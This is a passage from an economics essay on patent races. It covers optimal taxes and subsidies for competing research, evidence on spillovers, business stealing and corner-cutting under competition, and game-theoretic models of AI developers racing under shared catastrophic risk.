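All the taxes above stay constant because the basic model has no leaders or followers. Grossman and Shapiro add one intermediate step, so two firms must each complete two equally difficult stages, which can be thought of as research and development. Each firm knows immediately when the other has completed the first stage. The first firm to complete both wins the prize.

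When both firms have reached the last stage, they are in the basic race, and each follows the rule c′(h) = V − U. A firm that is a stage ahead follows the same rule, except that its place in the race is worth more. A firm that is a stage behind must draw level before it can win the prize, so it raises its intensity until its marginal cost equals the difference between the value of being level and the value of being behind.

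Suppose the prize, discount rate and yearly costs of the worked case apply to each stage. A firm's place is then worth $35.8 million when it is ahead, $2 million when it is behind, and $23.2 million when both firms are in the final stage. The leader would gain $64 million by winning, and the follower would gain $21 million by catching up. If the follower does catch up, each firm would gain $77 million by winning. The marginal cost of effort is 1,000h in millions of dollars, and setting it equal to these gains gives intensities of 0.064 for the leader, 0.021 for the follower, and 0.077 for each firm when both are in the final stage.

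Grossman and Shapiro prove that, in their model, the leader always works harder than the follower, and both work harder still if the follower draws level. The effect of one firm first pulling ahead is less certain, but in most of their simulations the leader speeds up and the follower slows down. The follower may give up altogether if fixed costs are high or the prize is small. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, reach similar conclusions with a different model, in which the leader makes the greater effort and efforts rise as the gap between them narrows.

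Laboratory experiments support part of this. Kassab and Xie (2025) paired volunteers in patent races and found that average effort was highest when the two were tied, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, an earlier test of Harris and Vickers's model, found that tied players invested more when they were nearer the end. But leaders did not invest more than followers who were only slightly behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not affect investment in the way the theory predicts. The evidence that people try hardest when tied is therefore better than the evidence on how leaders and followers differ.

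If effort changes during a race, the tax should change too. The next table continues the two-stage example, with the invention worth $100 million to society. It shows the tax that would bring each firm to the best intensity, provided the government announces all the rates in advance and keeps to them.

| Position | Intensity when racing | Best intensity | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, first stage | 0.030 | 0.026 | 2.8 |
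| One stage ahead | 0.064 | 0.061 | 5.9 |
| One stage behind | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.7 |
| Level, final stage | 0.077 | 0.050 | 37.5 |

A follower that catches up will pay a rate of 37.5, and this prospect cuts the value of catching up from $23.2 million to $12.5 million. That reduction provides most of the correction to the follower's effort, so its current rate can be low even though an untaxed follower works almost twice as hard as it should.

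A constant tax rate would do badly. If the government charged 37.5 from the start, completing the first stage would give a firm a position worth only $19 million, too little to make starting worthwhile for either firm. The tax would prevent a race worth $12.5 million to the two firms, just to limit overspending in a final stage they might never have reached together. A constant rate of 2.8 would be right at the beginning but would hardly slow the firms at the end, when each would work at 0.075 instead of 0.077.

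To vary the rate, the government has to know how far each firm has got. Grossman and Shapiro assume that firms see each other's progress immediately, but concede that real firms would learn of it late. A firm that would be taxed more when level with its rival in the final stage would also have a reason to hide that it had reached that stage.

A varying tax can also discourage firms from sharing results. A leader may license its first-stage discovery to the follower for a fee, which saves the follower from repeating the work but brings on the most intense part of the race. In the example without taxes, licensing raises the firms' combined payoff from $37.8 million to $46.5 million, so they have good reason to agree on a fee. With the taxes in the table, licensing would lower their combined payoff from $33.5 million to $25 million, so they would refuse, even though sharing the discovery would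 be worth $11 million to society. To keep the benefit of licensing, the government would have to pay the firms to share or reduce the tax on a level finish.

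## Do real industries race, and do they overspend?

Economists who measure the crowding effect usually call it business stealing. It is hard to separate from spillovers. If a firm's value rises slightly when other firms do more research, the firm may have learned a little from them, or it may have learned a lot but also lost many customers to them.

### Spillovers and business stealing

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by looking at which firms share technology and which share customers. A firm should benefit from research by firms with similar technology and lose from research by firms with the same customers, and these are often different firms. For instance, a camera maker and a maker of medical scanners may patent similar ways of processing images without competing for sales.

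The researchers measured closeness in technology from patents, which the US patent office sorts into several hundred classes. Two firms score 1 if they spread their patents over the classes in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no class in common. If one firm has all its patents in one class and the other has half in that class and half in another, they score 0.71. The researchers measured closeness in markets the same way, using sales in different industries instead of patents. For each firm, they then added up every other firm's accumulated research spending, weighted by closeness, once for technology and once for markets. This gave each firm two pools of outside research, one from its technological neighbours and one from its market rivals.

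In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) repeated the exercise with data up to 2015 on 1,985 listed American firms, compared with 705 in the original study. A firm's stock market value relative to its capital was about 3% higher when the pool of research by its technological neighbours was 10% larger, and about 0.8% lower when the pool of research by its market rivals was 10% larger.

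These patterns need not be causal, since a promising new technology may raise every firm's research and market value at once. Lucking and colleagues therefore used changes in state and federal tax credits, which alter how much research a firm's neighbours do for reasons unrelated to the firm's own prospects. With this method, the estimated harm from market rivals stayed the same, but the estimated benefit of technological neighbours to a firm's market value fell by two-thirds. Their estimated benefit to the firm's productivity, which is used to calculate what research is worth to society, did not fall.

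That estimate, for a firm with the median ratio of output to research, is

Private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.086/2) = 13.6%

Social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

The first number, 2.345, is the firm's yearly output for each dollar of its accumulated research. A firm's output rises by 0.015% when its own research stock rises by 1%, and by 0.231% when its technological neighbours' research rises by 1%. A firm loses 0.086% of its market value when its market rivals' research rises by 1%. Lucking and colleagues halve this last figure because they assume that half of the loss is lost output and the other half is lower prices.

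Only 3.5 points of the 13.6% private return are new output. The firm takes the other 10.1 points from its rivals, so business stealing makes up about three-quarters of what a typical firm gains from extra research. That would justify a heavy tax in a patent race with no other effects, but the same research also adds 54 points to the output of the firm's technological neighbours, more than five times what the firm takes from rivals.

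The social return excludes gains that only move from one firm to another. If it exceeds the private return, firms do too little research even after allowing for business stealing, and the right correction is a subsidy. Bloom and colleagues originally estimated a social return of 55.0% and a private return of 20.7%. Both pairs of estimates are close to Mansfield's 1977 figures, which came from a quite different method.

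The calculation is rough because it treats all firms as the same size and equally connected, and because nobody has measured how the loss to rivals divides between output and prices. If the whole loss were output, the private return would rise to 23.7%, still less than half the social return. The gap has also lasted. Using figures for the whole economy, Lucking and colleagues put the social return at 64% in 1985 and 61% in 2015. Spillovers were larger and rivalry weaker for about ten years around the dot-com boom, then both went back to roughly their earlier levels. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) reports estimates that £1 of research can generate £5 to £20 of social value.

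*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Charles Jones and John Williams, 2000) uses a growth model of the whole economy to weigh spillovers against business stealing and duplicated research. With plausible numbers, the model economy usually does too little research. The exceptions require both severe duplication and a high interest rate.

The severity of duplication is uncertain. Growth models often make the flow of new ideas proportional to research effort raised to a power between zero and one. If the power is one, doubling research doubles the flow of ideas, but if it is one half, doubling research yields only 41% more, because many of the extra researchers find what others would have found anyway. Lucking and colleagues show that their estimates fit a growth model of this kind, but they set the power at one for simplicity, since economists disagree about the right value. This simplification matters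 more for a race than for research in general, because duplication is a large part of what makes a race wasteful.

### Do firms respond to their rivals?

In a race with running costs, a firm works harder when its rivals do. Lucking and colleagues find a weak response of this kind. When the pool of research by a firm's market rivals is 10% larger, the firm's own research is about 0.5% higher relative to its sales. (They write 5.4%, but their coefficient of 0.054 implies a tenth of that.) They detected no such response before 1995, but it has grown since, to about 0.8% in the years from 2010.

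Rival firms that raise their research spending together may be racing, or they may be responding to the same opportunities. A discovery about how cells divide, for example, could lead every drug company to spend more on cancer research, whatever the others did. In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson tried to tell the two apart using ten large pharmaceutical firms' internal records on individual research programmes. They defined racing as a firm changing its investment in response to a rival's. Once they allowed for opportunities that all the firms could see, the firms' investments were only weakly related.

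Yet drug companies do seem to hurt one another. Among the high-technology industries that Bloom and colleagues compared, pharmaceuticals had the strongest business stealing, arguably because firms develop "me-too" drugs that resemble a competitor's. The two findings are compatible, because a firm can ignore the losses its success will cause rivals without adjusting its budget to theirs. A lack of visible racing is therefore weak evidence that firms spend the right amount.

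In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner studied whether disk drive makers' effort depended on being ahead or behind. He compared the firms' positions from 1971 to 1988 with how often they brought out better drives, and found that the firms trailing the leader were the most likely to improve. In Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race, by contrast, the leader always works harder. One possible reason for the difference is that disk drive makers could compete again over each new generation of drives, whereas in the model a single win ends the contest. A firm that is behind may also find improvement easier because it can learn from the leader's products.

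Neither industry behaved much like the simple models, but two industries are a small sample. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, note that there are very few empirical studies of innovation races, despite the large theoretical literature. They study scientists, who compete for credit for publishing first.

### Racing and the quality of the work

Scientists worry about being beaten. In a 1974 survey cited by Hill and Stein, nearly two-thirds of scientists said that another team had published their result first at least once. Racing may make scientists work faster, but also stop too soon.

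In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who has started a project decides how long to work on it. More time makes the result better but raises the risk that someone else will publish first. The runner-up still gets some credit, but the larger the gap in credit between first and second place, the less time each scientist takes. More important projects attract more competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will spend the least time on the most important projects and produce the lowest-quality work on them.

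To test this, Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a worldwide archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A laboratory grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays through it and builds a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Growing better crystals and refining the model for longer give a more accurate structure. The archive checks accuracy by standard methods, including how fine a detail the X-rays resolved and how well the model predicts data that the scientists set aside. Scientists can improve these scores only by doing better work. Few other fields have such a measure, because it is usually impossible to separate how well research was done from how interesting it is.

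Hill and Stein measured a project's promise by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result. The prediction used only what was known before anyone had solved the protein's structure, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. It explains about 18% of the variation in citations, so it is a rough guide to what scientists would have expected. They counted a project as a race if two teams worked on identical or very similar proteins and the second team submitted its structure before the first team's became public. This misses races in which the losing team gave up before submitting a structure.

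They then compared projects near the top of the range of promise (the 90th percentile) with projects near the bottom (the 10th). About 6% of the unpromising projects ended in a race, and the rate was nearly four percentage points higher among the promising ones. The average project took about 21 months from collecting the X-ray data to submitting the structure, and scientists finished the promising projects more than two months sooner than the unpromising ones. The promising structures were also worse by about 0.7 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size moves a typical structure from the middle of the range to about the bottom quarter.

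The difference in speed is less certain than the difference in quality. When Hill and Stein compared projects run by the same senior scientist, the promising ones took about a month and a half less time, which could be chance, but their quality was still about half a standard deviation lower. The archive also doesn't record when a laboratory began trying to grow its crystals. Growing them is often the slowest step, and a hurried team might cut it short.

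Hill and Stein tested whether work on promising proteins is worse because those proteins are harder to solve. Allowing for the size of the molecule made little difference to the results. They also looked at government-funded groups whose job is to solve a wide variety of structures, and which have less reason to hurry. These groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, while other scientists publish more than 80%. If difficulty were the reason, the link between promise and poor quality should have been as strong for these groups as for other scientists, but it was weaker. In a survey experiment with scientists from several fields, Hill and Stein also randomly varied how much competition the scientists believed they faced. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

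Other scientists usually correct the errors eventually, but improving a structure nearly always means repeating the experiment. That typically costs about $120,000, which is more than it would have cost for the first team to take longer. Hill and Stein estimate that since 1971 scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion improving structures that racing had made worse. The range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if the cost of an experiment is less certain.

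This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the corner-cutting that people fear in AI development. In both cases, a team can finish sooner by checking its work less, the first team to finish gets most of the benefit, and much of the harm from a mistake falls on others. Competition for patents may have the same effect. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend new research, connects the study to a worry that rewarding the first inventor to file leads inventors to refine their inventions less.

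The comparison with AI is imperfect. A poor protein structure stays in the archive until somebody improves it, and the damage is mostly wasted money. A dangerous AI system might do irreparable harm, which makes checking more valuable, but a racing developer still might not do more of it. AI companies could also be more careful than academic scientists because they risk lawsuits and the loss of customers if their products fail. The study is good evidence that people under competitive pressure check less, but it doesn't show how much less an AI company would check.

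### What governments do about it

Governments mostly act as though spillovers matter more than racing. They support research through grants, tax credits and generous deductions. The main US tax measure is the federal research credit, which dates from 1981, and many states add their own.

Under the simplified method of calculating the federal credit, a firm gets back 14% of whatever it spends on qualifying research above half its average for the previous three years. A firm that spends a steady $100 million a year therefore gets 14% of $50 million, or $7 million. If it spends an extra dollar in one year, it gains 14 cents at once, but its average rises and reduces its credits over the next three years by about 7 cents in total, so the lasting subsidy is closer to 7% than 14%.

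To see how credits and deductions combine, Lucking and colleagues use a standard formula for the after-tax cost of a dollar of research:

Cost = (1 − k − τ) / (1 − τ)

Here k is the credit rate and τ is the tax rate on profits. With no credit, the cost is 1 at any tax rate. An immediate deduction is therefore not a subsidy, because the government pays a share of the research cost through the deduction and later takes the same share of the profits. With a 7% credit and a 21% tax rate, the cost falls to 0.91.

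The formula assumes that firms can deduct their research costs immediately, but from 2022 to 2024 they could not. The 2017 tax law required them to spread the deduction over five years for research in the United States and fifteen years for research abroad. At a discount rate of 5%, the five-year rule raised the cost of a dollar of domestic research from $1 to about $1.03, before any credit. This was in effect a 3% tax on research, though Congress adopted the rule to raise revenue. A law of July 2025 restored the immediate deduction for domestic research but kept the fifteen-year rule for research abroad.

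None of these measures was designed to slow a race, and even the accidental tax was tiny compared with the 60% tax on running costs that would correct the two-firm worked case. The credit also applies equally to research that only one firm has thought of and research that many are pursuing, even if they are repeating the same experiments.

Akcigit, Hanley and Stantcheva (2022), in *Optimal Taxation and R&D Policies*, asked how a government should design research subsidies when it can't tell which firms are good at research. The government can see what a firm spends on laboratories and salaries, but not how well its managers choose projects or how hard they try. If it could see all of this, it would simply pay every firm for the benefits its research brings to others.

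They built a model of this problem and fitted it to data on American firms and their patents. In those data, firms that are good at research get disproportionately more from each dollar they spend. Such firms would invest heavily with little help, so a generous subsidy on every dollar gives them a large windfall. The government also has to be careful how much it offers weaker firms, since a strong firm could do less research to get the terms meant for a weak one.

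The best policy in the model subsidizes a firm's first dollars of research at a high rate and later dollars at a lower one. It also taxes additional profits at a lower rate as profits rise, which rewards firms that get good results. A simpler policy, with a single profit tax rate and the same falling subsidy rate, does almost as well. Akcigit and colleagues find that the falling subsidy rate matters much more than the shape of the profit tax.

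A falling subsidy rate would give the largest research spenders the least help with their last dollar. The case for it rests on firms' hidden ability, in a model with no race for a single prize, so it doesn't show that a falling rate would suit a race among a few very large firms. Akcigit and colleagues also take the size of spillovers from Bloom and colleagues, so their work isn't independent evidence that research should be subsidised. Bloom and colleagues found that small firms' research is worth less to society, because small firms tend to work in technological niches where few others can use what they learn. Taken alone, that would be a reason to favour large firms, but a government designing a subsidy would have to weigh their greater spillovers against the windfalls it would pay them.

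### From the average firm to a few AI developers

The evidence for subsidies describes a typical listed firm. The median firm in Lucking and colleagues' data spent about $5 million a year on research, while leading AI developers spend billions. The averages can still show how unusual an industry would have to be to reverse the conclusion. In Lucking and colleagues' formulas, the private return exceeds the social return if business stealing is more than five times as strong as average, or if spillovers are less than a fifth as strong. Smaller differences in both can also be enough. For example, if business stealing were twice as strong as average, spillovers would have to be below about 37% of the average.

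A few AI developers selling similar products to the same customers could plausibly take more business from each other than typical firms do. If they kept their methods secret, their spillovers could also be smaller. But they use similar techniques, so whatever leaks out is unusually useful to the others, and firms in other industries may gain a lot from using their products. It isn't clear whether the business they take from each other would outweigh these benefits.

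The method that separates the two effects won't work for leading AI developers. It relies on a sample of nearly two thousand firms, in which the companies working on similar technology are often not the ones competing for the same customers. Leading AI developers do both, and there are too few of them for a statistical comparison. Researchers would need other evidence, such as how quickly one developer's discoveries appear in another's systems and how many customers switch when one of them releases a better product.

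The estimates also measure social return by output. A product that sells well adds to output even if it harms people who never bought it, and the figures omit any small chance of a disaster that has not yet happened. This omission may be minor for most industries in the sample, but these harms and risks are the main reason people have proposed slowing AI developers down. The evidence gives some reason to expect that, apart from any shared danger, AI research deserves a subsidy as most research does. Any tax to reduce the danger would have to be set against that subsidy.

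## What changes when every racer adds to a shared risk of catastrophe?

In an ordinary patent race, the worst thing a rival can do to a firm is win. Research on advanced AI might also cause a disaster that harms all the racers and many people outside the race. That gives a government another possible reason to tax research, but its strength depends on how the danger arises. Slower research may make a catastrophe less likely, or it may only delay it.

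### Accidents during research

Suppose the research is dangerous. A firm with intensity h still succeeds at rate h, but also causes a catastrophe at rate eh. If e is 0.1, there is one catastrophe for every ten successes. A catastrophe ends the race, leaves every firm with nothing and does damage D to people outside the race.

The race now ends at rate H + eH, or gH if g stands for 1 + e. A firm's payoff before tax becomes

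U = (hV − c(h)) / (r + gH)

and the payoff to society, which also counts the outsiders' losses, becomes

S = (HW − eHD − nc(h)) / (r + gH)

An untaxed firm raises its intensity until c′(h) = V − gU, while the best intensity for society satisfies c′(h) = W − eD − gS. The tax that brings the firm to that intensity satisfies

t(1 − gh/(r + gH)) = (V − W) + eD + g(S − U)

where all the quantities are again those at the social optimum. On the right, V − W is the appropriability gap with its sign reversed, and it favours a subsidy as before. The term eD is the expected harm to outsiders from a unit of research. The last term arises because a firm can end the race for everybody, either by succeeding or by causing an accident, and S − U is what everybody else then loses. Since g is 1 + e, this term contains the ordinary crowding effect, S − U, and a smaller amount, e(S − U), for the stakes that others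 lose in an accident. Together, eD and e(S − U) make up the *hazard externality*, the part of the hazard's cost that the firm creates but does not bear.

In the worked case, two firms compete for a prize of $100 million. If the invention is worth $250 million to society and there is no danger, the right policy is a subsidy of about 18. The next table shows what happens as the harm to outsiders grows, with e fixed at 0.1. Dollar amounts are in millions.

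| Harm to outsiders (D) | Expected harm (eD) | Loss to others when the race ends, g(S − U) | Best intensity | Tax (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 141 | 0.086 | −14.5 |
| 463 | 46 | 104 | 0.076 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 62 | 0.063 | 18.8 |
| 2,000 | 200 | −4 | 0.030 | 63.9 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A tax becomes right once a catastrophe would cost outsiders more than about $463 million, which is less than twice the value of the invention. If e is only 0.01, or one catastrophe for every 100 successes, the threshold rises to about $5,450 million. Both figures follow roughly from the ordinary patent race, where a subsidy was right only if the invention was worth more than about $195 million to society. The danger reduces the invention's social value by eD, so a tax is right for an invention worth $250 million once eD exceeds about $50 million. If the harm were a thousand times the invention's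 value, one catastrophe for every 4,500 successes would be enough to justify a tax.

When D is 2,000, the loss to others is negative, which means the research is so dangerous that everybody except the firm would be slightly better off if the race ended. At 2,500, the expected harm equals the whole value of the invention. The best intensity is then zero, and the tax that achieves it takes the entire prize.

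Short of that point, the tax doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. With one catastrophe for every ten successes, the race ends in catastrophe one time in eleven, however fast the firms work. When D is 1,000, the tax of 18.8 extends the average race from 6.0 years to 7.2, which postpones both the invention and the catastrophe. Total welfare rises by only about $0.8 million, from $78.4 million to $79.2 million. Postponing a fatal catastrophe by a year does give its victims another year of life, but a tax that merely slows the race would prevent the catastrophe only if the risk were of a different kind.

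Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the same point about technology in general. They call the danger from developing something new *transition risk*. If each experiment carries its own fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and only abandoning some of them lowers it. In a later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises the total risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation.

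In a laboratory where hurried people make more mistakes, e could rise with a firm's intensity. Suppose e is proportional to intensity and equals 0.1 at the untaxed intensity of 0.077. If each firm slows to 0.05, e falls to 0.065, and the chance that the race ends in catastrophe falls from about 9% to 6%. The formula above treats e as constant, so it would understate the right tax.

### Danger in the finished system

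The research may be harmless but its product dangerous. Suppose the winning system has a chance q of causing a catastrophe, whoever wins. For society, this resembles an ordinary patent race for an invention worth W minus the expected harm to everyone. If the invention is worth $250 million and the expected harm, all of it to outsiders, is $100 million, the right tax is 16.4, the same as for an invention worth $150 million. That tax lengthens the average wait from 6.5 years to 7.7 but does not change q. If the expected harm is more than W, there should be no research at all, and a tax that only slows the firms would delay the invention without preventing it.

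One might expect the racers to be careful for their own sakes, since they would be among the victims. Let a catastrophe cost each racer X, whoever causes it, and let V be the expected prize after allowing for the chance that a catastrophe destroys it. A racer's payoff is then

U = (hV − HqX − c(h)) / (r + H)

and it raises its intensity until c′(h) = V − qX − U. The expected loss qX lowers the gain from winning, but it also appears in U, because a rival's success would bring the same loss. If R is the rivals' total success rate, substituting for U shows that a racer gives the loss only

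r / (r + R)

of the weight it gives the prize. With a discount rate of 5% and rivals who succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

This is because holding back only delays the loss. Suppose a catastrophic system would cost a racer an expected $100 million, and its rivals will build one in two years on average if it doesn't. That prospect already costs the racer about $91 million in present value. By not building the system today, the racer saves the remaining $9 million but gives up the prize. If the rivals were slower, with a total rate of 0.05, the racer would give the loss a weight of 50%, and with no rivals it would give the loss full weight.

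### Danger that falls as people learn

Slower research can prevent a catastrophe if people use the extra time to learn how to avoid one. Suppose a system finished today would have a 10% chance of being catastrophic, and that safety research halves this chance every five years. If the two firms in the worked case race at 0.077 each, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 5.3%. If a tax slows them to 0.05 each, the chance falls to 4.2%. The reduction is modest because a slower race may still end quickly by luck.

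Delay also adds risk if some dangerous systems are already in use. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this *state risk*, and argue that it is often a reason to move faster, since faster progress means less time at each dangerous stage. A society that faces a 1% risk each year until some safer technology arrives has nearly a 10% chance of disaster if it waits ten years, and 18% if it waits twenty. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

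But the 2024 version also gives an example in which speed is disastrous. The hazard at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², because safety improves with time regardless of technology. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, civilisation has about a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If technology grows like (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the chance is zero, because the dangers grow too fast for safety to catch up.

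Gan combines these possibilities. In his model of AI development, part of the hazard comes from having systems of a given ability, and part from the jump to stronger ones, whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both parts. Slowing down therefore reduces risk if the added knowledge lowers it more than the longer exposure raises it, as happens in his calibration. If people learned nothing about safety in the meantime, delay would only add exposure, and neither racing companies nor a common rule would slow development.

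### Tan's cancellation effect

A racer that gives a shared catastrophe 9% of its proper weight is still somewhat deterred. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not affect when racers deploy. He studies a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do all the cognitive work people do. As in the race between Barzel's farmers, whoever moves slightly earlier is sure to be first.

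Two players, such as the United States and China, each decide when to deploy. Deployment costs I, and there is a chance p that the system is safe. If it is safe, the player that deploys it (the leader) gets a prize of V and the other (the follower) gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose X. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: pV − (1 − p)X − I

Follower: −(1 − p)X

A player prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. The term (1 − p)X appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out, and the player deploys as soon as V reaches I/p. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". A player with no rival would deploy only if it expected to gain, which requires V to be at least (I + (1 − p)X)/p.

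Suppose that deployment costs $10 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $200 billion. A player with no rival would wait until the prize was worth $62.5 billion, but the racers deploy at $12.5 billion. If the prize is $40 billion, the leader expects to lose $18 billion but deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose $40 billion if its rival deployed first. Both would lose nothing if neither deployed.

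Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens it. If each player would lose $1,000 billion, a player with no rival would wait until the prize reached $262.5 billion, while the racers would still deploy at $12.5 billion. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Because the potential loss there counts only against striking, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

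The likelihood of a catastrophe still affects the racers' threshold, because the leader gets the prize only if the system is safe. If p fell from 80% to 40%, the threshold would double to $25 billion. Learning that AGI was more likely to go wrong would therefore delay the racers somewhat, but learning that the consequences would be worse would not.

Tan compares the race with the choice of a planner that adds the two players' payoffs and so counts both players' losses. If a catastrophe would cause each player to lose $200 billion, the planner would wait until the prize reached $112.5 billion. Even a player that deployed only when it expected to gain would deploy too soon. The planner's threshold would be higher still if it also counted the losses of people outside the race, which are the main reason for the catastrophe part of a research tax.

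A charge that only the leader pays would not cancel. Tan shows that if deploying an unsafe system cost the leader an extra 2X, its threshold would rise to the planner's. He would make players post the money beforehand and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, since nobody could collect a fine after the worst disasters. He concedes that no player could post twice the cost of global ruin, but notes that a smaller charge would still raise the threshold. (He also considers sharing the prize.)

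### How much of the cancellation survives?

The exact cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys at the same moment, with a system that is just as likely to fail, and the failure costs both players equally. Holding back then does nothing to protect the player. If it would reduce the player's own chance of suffering a catastrophe by an amount z, the threshold becomes

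(I + zX) / p

The size of the catastrophe matters again unless z is exactly zero. The table below gives thresholds in billions of dollars, using the same $10 billion cost and the same 80% chance that the player's own system is safe. It leaves out discounting and assumes that a player that holds back doesn't deploy later.

| If the player holds back, its rival | Chance of catastrophe | Threshold if X is 200 | Threshold if X is 1,000 |
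|---|---|---|---|
| deploys at once, with an equally safe system | 20% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| deploys a year later, with a safer system | 15% | 25 | 75 |
| deploys at once or never, with equal chances | 10% | 37.5 | 137.5 |
| never deploys | 0% | 62.5 | 262.5 |
| deploys at once, with a less safe system | 30% | any prize | any prize |

The cancellation occurs only in the first row. In the next two, a larger catastrophe deters the player, but it still deploys at an expected loss for some prizes. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of $200 billion and the rival would deploy a year later, the player deploys once the prize reaches $25 billion but expects to gain only above $62.5 billion. The suicide region is more robust than the cancellation because it requires only some chance that the catastrophe would happen even if the player didn't deploy.

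In the last row, a larger catastrophe makes the player more eager to deploy. Tan calls this added incentive a "saviour premium", which equals X times the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. Both players can have this incentive at once, because each may believe that its own system is safer, though at most one of them can be right. Tan argues that a limited disaster that made everyone fear AGI more could therefore speed up the race. If a player trusted its rival's safety work more than its own, fear of a larger catastrophe would instead make it more willing to let the rival go first.

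Tan also assumes that both players would lose the same amount in a catastrophe. If the leader lost a tenth more than the follower, the threshold would be $17.5 billion when the follower's loss is $200 billion, and $37.5 billion when it is $1,000 billion. He leaves unequal losses for later research.

The patent race with a dangerous winner is a fuller test because both racers choose how hard to work. Tan's result is the limiting case in which a rival is about to succeed, so R is very large and the weight r/(r + R) is close to zero. At ordinary speeds, the loss has some influence.

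In the worked case, let Y be a racer's own expected loss, qX, when either firm succeeds. If Y is zero, each firm chooses an intensity of 0.077. If Y is $100 million, the same as the expected prize, each chooses less than half that, 0.033. Each firm's payoff is then −$33 million, although both would get zero if neither did any research. If research costs a tenth as much, at 50h² million dollars a year, the firms move faster and the same loss deters them much less, lowering their intensity only from 0.68 to 0.63.

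Like Tan's players, these firms race at an expected loss, here once Y exceeds about $33 million. But they stop if the catastrophe is bad enough, which Tan's players do not. When research costs 500h², no racing equilibrium exists once Y exceeds $108 million. When it costs 50h², the limit is about $401 million.

If Y is more than $100 million, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, since winning would cost it more than the prize. With the cheaper research, if the expected loss is between $100 million and $401 million, each firm therefore does what it expects the other to do, so either both race or both stop.

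In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in a different model. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while knowledge of safety advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a hazard that could end their profits. The paper studies equilibria in which each firm's choice depends only on the current state of technology and safety. If the hazard is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. At middling levels, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, and at high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

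In their simplest case, the firms weigh faster profit growth against the risk of losing everything. Suppose that profits grow by 4% a year if both firms race, and that safety advances at half their top speed, so keeping pace with it would reduce profit growth to 2%. If racing carries a constant hazard of more than 2% a year, two firms that start level with safety are both better off keeping pace. Whether they do so also depends on how each would respond if the other raced ahead.

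Tan's comparison leaves out a rival's ability to see restraint and respond to it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms stop for good and assume at first that each sees immediately when the other stops. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. A firm that is ready to stop if its rival does can stop first, knowing that the rival will follow. In one of their examples, when the two firms are level and one stands still, the other's profits rise at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time as it develops the technology a little further. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises at a rate of 40%, and the firms stop by time 3.5. If the hazard starts at 0.4, they stop by 1.7, and if it starts at 0.8, they stop at once.

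This depends on quick detection and on trust. It can be rational for both firms to race until disaster strikes if each learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, or thinks its rival is too likely to be a reckless type that never stops. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also lead a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore make an early stop impossible, until detection is fast enough to make it possible again.

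Researchers who study races between countries also disagree with Tan about the effect of a larger danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less effort put into reducing risk. When the perceived risks of going faster exceed the advantage of being first, the countries may still go faster, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise suggests that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could count on the other to do so, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would race whatever the other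 did.

Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that the countries in their model are choosing whether to start a race, while the players in his are already in one and assume their rival will accelerate. That describes the difference fairly, but it makes his result depend on what players believe about their rival. Players don't have to hold that belief, however large the catastrophe, and a tax or an agreement that applies to both of them could change it.

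When racing and stopping are both equilibria, a tax can end a race. With the cheaper research and an expected loss of $200 million for each firm, the firms may race at 0.58 each if there is no tax. A tax of 20 slows them to 0.40, and they still reach the dangerous invention, but later. Once the tax exceeds about 32, the racing equilibrium disappears and only the stopping equilibrium remains. If the government later removed the tax, neither firm would have a reason to restart alone, because each firm's expected loss is larger than its prize.

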